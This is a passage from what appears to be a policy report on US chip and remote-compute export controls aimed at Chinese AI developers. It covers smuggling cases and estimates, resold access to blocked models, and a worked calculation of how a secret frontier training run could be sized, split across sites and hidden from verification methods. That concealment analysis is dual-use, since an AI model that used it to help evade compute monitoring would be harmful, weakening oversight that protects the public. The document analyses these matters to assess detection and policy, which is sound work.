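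The largest gap is the United States. A chip that an American data centre buys from an American supplier has not been exported, so the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects the government to address this. BIS may struggle to do it alone, because sales to companies operating in the United States aren't exports, even when the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A restriction meant to stop training from moving to Malaysia could therefore push some of it to the United States, where the government has more ways to monitor it but, for now, fewer powers under export law to stop it.

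Small rentals also remain legal. A Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. That would be enough to run existing models or do small experiments, but not to train a frontier model. Linking the sites would bring the rentals back under the rule.

### What has happened since the rule took effect

The clearest reported change concerns Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose GLM-5.5 model was due in November. Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, recounts a November 26 Reuters report that the model was behind schedule. One Reuters source said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The missed date is an observation from unnamed people, but the longer delay is a forecast. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations also forecast that the time between that company's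 major releases could more than double if it loses all its overseas computing.

It is too early to attribute Zhipu's delay to the rule. Reuters published its report only a week after the rule took effect, and existing landlords had until February to apply for permission. Some may have stopped serving Chinese customers early to avoid trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region, as one would expect if tenants had left or landlords had turned them away. But models often miss their release dates for ordinary technical reasons.

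American companies were also making distillation harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that this would affect Chinese developers sooner than the loss of rented compute would, because they use other models' outputs to refine their own models between major releases. He expected the loss of compute to mainly affect pretraining, the long initial run that gives a flagship model its basic abilities. If Chan is right, the rule's main effects will appear in models due in 2027. The effects will also differ between companies. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than others do. DeepSeek plans to train its next model mainly on Huawei chips.

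ChinaTalk predicts that the rule will extend the United States' lead in computing power by about six months if Commerce enforces it, and the Institute for Progress figures imply a similar effect. Without remote access, China would have 3.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.6 million in 2026, and 6.0 million instead of 8.8 million in 2027. If its remaining supply grew steadily between those dates, it would reach 4.6 million about five months late. This estimate assumes that China loses all its rented compute and replaces none of it, so five months is closer to an upper limit than a best guess for 2026.

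A six-month delay in compute may not delay models by six months. The institute put the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1 but estimated that Chinese models trailed by only about six and a half months, so Chinese developers evidently do a lot with less hardware. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, based mainly on the assumption that restrictions on distillation also work.

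It is also unclear whether Commerce will use the tool that the Treasury and the National Security Council gave it, according to ChinaTalk. If Commerce grants licenses generously, most of the rented compute would stay where it is.

### Whether training in Malaysia was easier to see and control

Six months before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the United States may have left cloud access open deliberately, preferring that Chinese companies train frontier models in Malaysia if they were going to train them anyway. In this account, the access let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, earned money for American cloud providers, and could be withdrawn later. Carnegie inferred this purpose because neither Congress nor the administration had acted, but disagreement between government departments would explain the delay equally well.

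The argument about control is persuasive because a Malaysian data centre needs new Nvidia chips, spare parts and American customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off all three. In the November rule, Commerce warns that it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies, The Vanguard USA reports. Washington has no comparable leverage over a cluster already running in Shanghai.

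Malaysia has also cooperated. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for moving advanced American chips through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In November 2026 its trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Visibility was weaker in practice than in principle. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer uses and for how long, but it may not know who ultimately controls the customer. The engineers with the hard drives, for example, worked through a Malaysian company. The chip owner also doesn't normally learn what the customer is training or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. Within one year, independent estimates of the share of China's compute that was accessed remotely ranged from a fifth to more than a third. Washington therefore probably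 lacked a clear view, although intelligence agencies may have known more than the public did.

The new ownership checks should improve visibility into rentals that continue under licence, but they will reduce visibility into any company that responds by buying smuggled chips or moving its training to Chinese hardware at home. Washington can use its leverage over companies that rent out computing power only while their customers still have a reason to rent from them.

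### Whether safety rules drive developers abroad

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan that warned of "regulatory arbitrage." The term usually means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. OpenAI used it for an advantage that Chinese developers would gain without moving if individual American states passed their own AI laws, because their American competitors would have to comply.

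In August 2024, OpenAI sent a letter opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so moving away would not exempt it. He added that the industry had predicted the same exodus over the state's privacy law, and that it never happened. The governor vetoed the bill, so Kwon's prediction was not tested.

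In "Mutually Assured Deregulation" (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes that a country can gain a lasting lead by dropping its safety rules, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment, because companies dislike not knowing what they might be liable for. His evidence weakens the case for giving up safety rules to develop AI faster, but it doesn't show that developers would stay in a country with strict rules. If capabilities spread as fast as he believes, a developer that left might catch up easily.

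Few moves to escape AI safety rules have been documented, and the clearest involves self-driving cars. In December 2016 Uber began testing them in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Permit holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a human driver took over. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no special permit. In March 2018 one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed the inattentive safety driver, but also cited Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

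The Uber case matches the displacement argument's predictions. Uber left California because of a safety rule, chose a state with weaker oversight, and no longer had to report what its cars did. But this is only one case, and the same crash could have happened in California, where Uber obtained a permit within three months of leaving. Moving a small fleet of cars to a neighbouring state is also much easier than moving a frontier developer, with its researchers, investors and data centres, to another country.

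Companies have moved for other reasons. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and press reports linked the move to American limits on investment and chips. This move and the rentals in Malaysia show that developers will cross borders for resources. A safety rule doesn't take away those resources, so a developer has less to gain by leaving, unless compliance becomes very expensive.

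### Rules that apply wherever the developer is

California's permit rule covered testing on Californian roads, so Uber could escape it by testing elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It can also apply to companies outside the EU when people inside it use their systems' output. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai but keeps its European customers has the same obligations as before.

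Under a rule that covers only local development, a company gains by moving whenever moving costs less than complying. Under a market-access rule, moving saves nothing as long as the company keeps selling in the regulated market, and it would give up that market only if complying cost more than the profit it earns there. Suppose complying with either rule costs 50, moving costs 20 and the market yields a profit of 200. The company would move to avoid the local rule but would comply with the market-access rule.

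The size of the market therefore determines how demanding such a rule can be. The EU can demand a lot from companies that want to sell to its hundreds of millions of consumers, while a small country that copied its law might lose the products. Penalties also matter, because a company may sell without complying. For providers of general-purpose models, fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

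When companies object to European rules, they usually hold back a product rather than move. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Google launched its Bard chatbot in most of the world that May but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta announced it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, and Apple postponed its main AI features there until 2025.

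These cases show how companies react to market-access rules in general, but they provide little evidence about safety requirements. Google and Meta were responding mainly to privacy law, and Apple to a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. Companies can also use a delay to put pressure on regulators, so their stated reasons warrant some caution.

Withholding a product protects Europeans from harms that depend on local use, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, but does much less to prevent harms that cross borders. Meta still trained the models it withheld from Europe and released them elsewhere, so the rule neither moved nor prevented any training. The AI Act also exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use outside Europe, or a government laboratory with no customers there, has no European sales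 to lose.

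## Smuggled chips, resold access and hidden projects

Regulators can apply a rule to developers in other countries only if they know who those developers are and what they are doing. Some people respond to restrictions by hiding this information. They smuggle chips or reach a blocked model through someone else's account, and a few might try to train a powerful model in secret. Smuggling and secret training affect who can develop AI. Resold accounts and employees' use of forbidden AI tools mainly affect who can use existing models, so they are weaker evidence about whether a restriction on development has backfired.

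### What investigators have found

The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a case in which a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping paperwork and received more than $50 million from China. Investigators seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, who had not stood trial when the department announced the case in December 2025.

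In a larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other men over the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that at least $510 million worth went on to China. In December 2025 a US export-control officer visited a warehouse to check on the servers and was shown dummies, according to Mint, but the visit still helped the prosecution.

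Suspicion of smuggling can last a long time without a public finding, as in the investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) collects press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. But when Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found only about 86,000 chips. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of the chips by visiting more warehouses, without saying how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

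US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added it and six other companies to the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist, only in November 2026. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026) reports that four government departments had wanted this for months. Suppliers now need a licence to sell American technology to these companies, and Commerce will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred.

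Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. He conceded under oath that some chips had been smuggled into China, but said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

### Estimates of the total

The most detailed estimate of smuggled computing power comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

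Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips had been smuggled into China. The first started with alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that journalists and investigators had uncovered about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000.

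The assumed detection rate has the largest effect on the first calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and regarded anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. In the list of cases, two unproven ones, Super Micro servers (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up almost nine tenths of the alleged volume. Hao Global contributes only 1,776 chips, the number that Epoch AI believes, based on the plea deal, reached China.

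CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI used the same method for its grey-market calculation. Because the three estimates share assumptions, their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that restricted Nvidia hardware needing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Tom's Hardware converted this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by counting only the power the chips themselves draw. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers servers and cooling, at about 1.4 kW per chip in total, it corresponds to about 1.1 million H100s.

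| Source | What the estimate covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, via Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Institute for Progress, via Mint | Share of China's AI compute in 2026 | 22% | Not reported |
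| SemiAnalysis, via Tom's Hardware | Power needed by restricted chips in China | Over 1.5 GW | Not reported |

Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs than exporters have to hide them from Malaysian customs. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but customs totals do not show which servers contained restricted chips.

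Direct evidence from inside China covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found records of Chinese universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that an Israeli security firm detected 32 of Nvidia's banned B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). These counts may be small because the trade is minor or because buyers hide it well.

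After that discovery, Nvidia argued that diversion amounted to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", which cover only the smuggling that prosecutors find. The company also compared smuggled chips with the tens of millions it has sold in approved countries. This makes the smuggled chips look unimportant even if they form a large part of China's supply.

### How much smuggling undoes the chip controls

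The April 2025 ban on the H20 chip was close to a natural experiment. Before the ban, Chinese companies legally bought H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s over roughly a year, or around 50,000 per quarter. The Financial Times then found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Taken at face value, these figures mean that smugglers replaced most of the computing power the ban removed.

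That comparison almost certainly overstates the ban's effect. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers were already bringing in about 50,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, so much of the later trade would probably have happened anyway. Smugglers were also selling chips more powerful than the H20, and customers may have wanted those even if they could buy H20s. But grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban in July 2025, which suggests that the ban had caused some of that demand.

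Buyers turn to smugglers partly because Chinese policy and American licence conditions discourage purchases that Washington would permit. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200 chips have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025, although Washington has approved far larger shipments.

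The Institute for Progress figures imply about 1 million smuggled H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly as many as Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting both doubles the hypothetical leakage rates given earlier for renting alone. Leakage from the chip controls as a whole would then be about 40% if they blocked purchases of 5 million H100-equivalents, and about 100% if they blocked only 2 million. At 100%, even a small increase in hazard or loss of visibility would make the controls backfire. The evidence does not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

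When a well-known developer uses smuggled chips, relative hazard is probably near 1, as with rented chips. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which Moonshot disputes. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model on thousands of chips smuggled into China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Nvidia called the smuggling claims far-fetched. Even if both reports are accurate, the companies hid their hardware but remained visible as developers, since both publish their models. Smuggled chips are more worrying when they go to a military laboratory or a project that publishes nothing, but no estimate shows how many do.

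The remote-access rule could increase smuggling. Industry officials told Mint that some small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to send their chips to China than to find new tenants. If a fifth of the rented chips went to China, the rule would still deny Chinese developers the other four fifths, but Washington would lose track of the smuggled chips.

Enforcement has been thin. Only eight American export-control officers worked in embassies worldwide in 2025, and only one covered Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress provides the money. More officers should detect a larger share of smuggling, so known cases could rise even as smuggling falls.

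### Blocked models and forbidden tools

Some American developers also refuse to serve customers in China. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its API in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Anthropic's Claude models in China through foreign intermediaries.

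This trade mainly gives people use of the model, which stays on Anthropic's servers, where safeguards still apply to each request. But Anthropic sees the reseller's account instead of the user's, which makes it harder to investigate or exclude someone who is misusing the model. Users also have to trust a reseller who can read every message. Some resellers sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data, so a restriction on use can end up supplying developers with data.

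Nobody has published a reliable count of the resellers' customers. The available figures cover Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude made for this purpose, and in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba alone. These figures show that blocks do not stop determined companies, but they don't measure how many ordinary users get around the blocks or give up.

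Employers face a similar problem when they forbid AI tools. The consultancy Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the survey as evidence that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unmonitored tools.

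The survey's 69% is the share of organisations that suspected or had evidence of forbidden use by at least one employee. It doesn't measure how much forbidden use continued. An organisation whose ban stopped nine employees out of ten would count the same as one whose ban stopped nobody. The survey also covers only the use of finished products, so it doesn't show whether developers hide their work.

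### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT gives better evidence, because researchers could compare behaviour before and after it. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority announced that OpenAI must stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in output in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. If output would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference between the two changes measures the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after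 the ban and then recovered.

The researchers used daily data on Google searches and on Tor, software that disguises a user's location, to find out whether Italians were evading the ban. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted combination of other countries whose earlier figures had moved like Italy's. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose significantly higher in the real Italy than in the synthetic one. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that users had adapted quickly, after a short disruption to their work.

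The study does not directly observe anyone using ChatGPT during the ban, and programmers could also have recovered by turning to other AI tools or working without them. The estimate of a general 50% fall in output is even less certain, because it is hard to reconcile with a later paper on the same ban. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks.

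The evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block is stronger, and it shows how fast people can respond to a restriction on use. An individual can get around a national block within hours and at little cost, but a developer who needs tens of thousands of chips cannot evade restrictions that quickly or cheaply. The leakage rate for use is therefore a poor guide to the rate for development.

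### What a secret training project would have to hide

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone training a frontier model in secret. Its likely size can still be calculated. Suppose a project wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and to finish in 90 days:

- Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the project needs 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
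- An H100-class chip running at 40% of its maximum speed provides about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the project needs about 32,000 chips.
- At 1.4 kW per chip, including servers and cooling, these chips draw about 45 MW, as much as roughly 37,000 average American homes.

The project would have to hide its purchases, waste heat and staff as well as its building. The chips alone would cost about $800 million at $25,000 each, the price implied by several of the smuggling cases. Almost all of the electricity would turn into heat, which the site would have to release into air or water. Suppliers would know about the transformers and cooling equipment. The project would also need researchers and technicians, who may change jobs, talk to colleagues or suddenly stop publishing.

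Spreading the same run over 180 days shrinks the site to 16,000 chips and about 22 MW, but the operators must keep it hidden for twice as long. A real project would also need computing power for experiments and failed runs, so the figures for one successful run are closer to a minimum than a total.

Getting enough chips no longer looks impossible, since the 32,000 needed are about 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers. One seller described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. At that size, the project would need more than 100 orders, and each would involve more people who might notice that one customer was gathering a large cluster.

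A secret state project would be much easier to hide than the illegal private labs Belrose describes, even if both needed the same number of chips. The government could provide the electricity itself, put the site on a military base and punish people who talked. Its own regulators would also be unlikely to expose the project.

### Algorithmic progress makes hidden projects smaller

A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut the example to about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW, small enough to fit inside an ordinary data centre. How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress:

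| Estimate | Time to halve the compute needed | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% range: 5 to 14) | 27 months (17 to 47) |
| Amodei, personal guess, January 2025 | About 6 months (fourfold gain per year) | 20 months |

The middle estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models published over about a decade and separated the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) instead measured how much computing was needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. The tenfold times in the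 table assume that progress continues at a steady rate.

A small hidden project might gain less from some algorithmic advances than a large public one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations at small scale and searched the literature for others. Together these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while Ho and colleagues' work implied a 22,000-fold gain. Further experiments suggested that much of the missing gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over earlier designs grows with the amount of computing used.

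A covert project can benefit from the best methods only if it knows them, so if leading companies keep theirs secret, it has to rediscover or steal them. A team that matches today's best models three years from now would be well behind by then, because the leading developers benefit from better algorithms too. Its model would still be dangerous if it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, because that harm does not depend on being first.

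### Whether anyone would find it

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and reports from insiders, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others require inspections or special chip features. The study describes how a country could try to defeat each method, which is a reason to combine several.

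In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) were cautiously optimistic that countries could eventually check whether projects using thousands of advanced chips comply. They identified six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. And monitoring devices help only when inspectors know where the chips are, so finding an undeclared site depends heavily on informants, purchase records and intelligence.

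Neither study measured how often these methods would find a real hidden data centre. Past efforts to find secret facilities are somewhat encouraging. In September 2009, Western leaders revealed that they had been tracking an underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in Iran, which didn't start enriching until more than two years after the announcement. But such successes are a biased sample, because nobody can count the sites that stayed secret.

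The Super Micro case shows how power requirements can help expose diverted servers. Grunewald points out that the servers that reportedly went to a Bangkok company would have needed over 100 MW of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred. An investigator could therefore suspect, without seeing the servers, that they had gone elsewhere. This method works less well in China, where a 45 MW cluster can sit among many legitimate data centres. Satellites can show that a building consumes a lot of power, but not whether its chips are used to recommend videos or train a frontier model. If SemiAnalysis is right about the 1.5 GW of restricted hardware, most of it is running in places that no public investigation has identified.

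### Training spread over many small sites

A project could try to avoid notice by dividing its chips among small sites. Processors normally exchange results constantly during training, which is difficult over ordinary internet connections. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng, Rusu and colleagues, 2023) showed that groups of processors can combine their results much less often. In its test, training across eight groups worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

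Public projects have since used related methods across continents. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) using computers in several countries. At the standard estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ in the example. The project shows that distant computers can train a useful model together, but it doesn't show that hidden sites could train a frontier model. Sites training a larger model must exchange more data, and a delay or failure at one site can hold up the others.

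Splitting a project also creates more sites that could be discovered. Suppose it divides the 45 MW among 30 sites of 1.5 MW, each with an independent 2% chance of discovery during the run. The chance that someone finds at least one site is then 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Splitting the project would make discovery less likely only if a single large site had more than a 45% chance of being found. The sites would probably share suppliers, staff and a network, so investigators who found one might find the rest. A tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce the 30 sites to three, and the chance of discovery to about 6%.

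## Slowing down while a rival state continues

A rival state can gain from a restriction by continuing its own development. Suppose the United States slows its AI developers and China does not. The American lead shrinks every month, and if the slowdown lasts long enough, China becomes the first to build AI that can automate AI research or transform its armed forces. American regulators would have no authority over that work and little knowledge of it. If Chinese developers were also less careful, the most dangerous step in AI development would be taken with fewer precautions. The safety research Americans did during the slowdown might be wasted, because they would no longer be building the most capable systems.

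Whether a rival state overtakes a leading country that slows down depends on the size of the lead, how much and for how long the leader slows, and how much of the rival's progress comes from following the leader.

### How quickly a slowdown uses up a lead

Let *G* be the lead in months, *s* the leader's new speed as a fraction of its old speed, and *T* the length of the slowdown in months. Let *d* be the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader. During the slowdown the leader makes *sT* months of progress, measured at the old speed. The rival's independent work adds (1 − *d*)*T*, as before. The rest of its progress slows along with the leader and adds only *dsT*. Subtracting the rival's progress from the leader's gives the change in the lead, so:

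Lead afterwards = *G* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)*T*

A leader that is seven months ahead and spends a year at half speed keeps one month of its lead if *d* = 0 and four months if *d* = 0.5. Both values are assumptions, because nobody has measured *d*.

The term (1 − *s*)*T* is the delay, or the progress the leader gives up. A year at half speed and a six-month stop both delay the leader by six months.

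| Assumed *d* | Lead after 12 months at half speed | Lead after 24 months at half speed | Longest delay before the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | −5 months | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 2.5 months | −2 months | 9.3 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 1 month | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 5.5 months | 4 months | 28 months |

A negative number means the rival has taken the lead. The formula is only a rough guide beyond that point, because the rival no longer has anyone to follow.

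If *d* is above zero, the slowdown also delays the rival. With *d* = 0.5, a year at half speed sets the rival back by three months of progress. This is the opposite of leakage, since restricting one country's developers reduces activity in another.

The formula doesn't account for the rival speeding up because it sees a chance to win, as Belrose predicted it would. If the rival's independent work ran 20% faster during the leader's year at half speed, the leader would lose a further 2.4 months with *d* = 0 and fall behind. With *d* = 0.5, the leader would lose a further 1.2 months and still be almost three months ahead.

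### How far ahead the United States is

The seven months in the example come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI dates models by their public release, which probably understates the US lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis therefore adds about two months to the lead.

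Some estimates are lower. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives researchers' estimates of three to six months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, but that figure doesn't directly compare Chinese and American models. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between the Chinese GLM-5.3 and the American Claude Opus 5.5.

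The gap looks much smaller as a percentage. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That can be consistent with a lag of several months, because scores near the top of a test may take a long time to rise by a few per cent.

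The estimates in months all measure how long ago the frontier reached the level that Chinese models have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is a forecast that depends on future chips, talent and methods. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly argues that policymakers should ask what the gap would become if the United States slowed down.

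### What the compute advantage is worth

Analysts who think the United States has room to slow down rely more on its advantage in chips than on its current lead in models. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top US labs have 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the institute looked at how capabilities have risen with compute in the past and concluded that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.

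If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 16-fold advantage consists of four doublings of about 3.25 months each. If American labs gave up half their compute, this part of their lead would fall from 13 months to just under 10. Because that is a loss of only a quarter, ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

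Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought), reaches a similar conclusion from different numbers. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he suggests might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because research is hard to divide into parallel tasks.

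These two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If so, a lab that gave up half its research compute would still work at about 70% of its old speed, and would have to give up nearly three quarters to fall to half speed. This extrapolates far from one rough estimate, but it suggests that a cap on research compute would reduce a lead more slowly than the size of the cut implies.

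The published ratios differ mainly because they compare different things:

| Source | What it compares | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, via ChinaTalk | Compute available to the top labs | About 16 to 1 |
| Parrack | All AI compute in each country | About 9 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading US lab and one Chinese counterpart | About 3.5 to 1 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI computing power that each country produces | About 50 to 1 |

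The production ratio, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is the highest because it excludes chips that China imports, smuggles or rents. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. National totals include chips that serve ordinary customers, while a ratio between labs covers only the chips those labs can use.

The ratios of 16 and 3.5 are harder to reconcile because both compare labs. The institute compared groups of companies and Parrack compared individual ones, so the choice of companies probably explains much of the difference. ByteDance, for example, has far more chips than a start-up such as DeepSeek. Reports also mix up the figures. 80,000 Hours gives 16 to 1 as the ratio between the two countries, rather than between their top labs.

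Parrack considers the objection that the national ratio would matter more if Beijing pooled China's chips in one project. If the United States had nine units of compute, China had one, and the largest American lab controlled a fifth of the American total, that lab would have 1.8 units. Its advantage over a pooled Chinese project would be less than two to one, unless American companies pooled their chips too.

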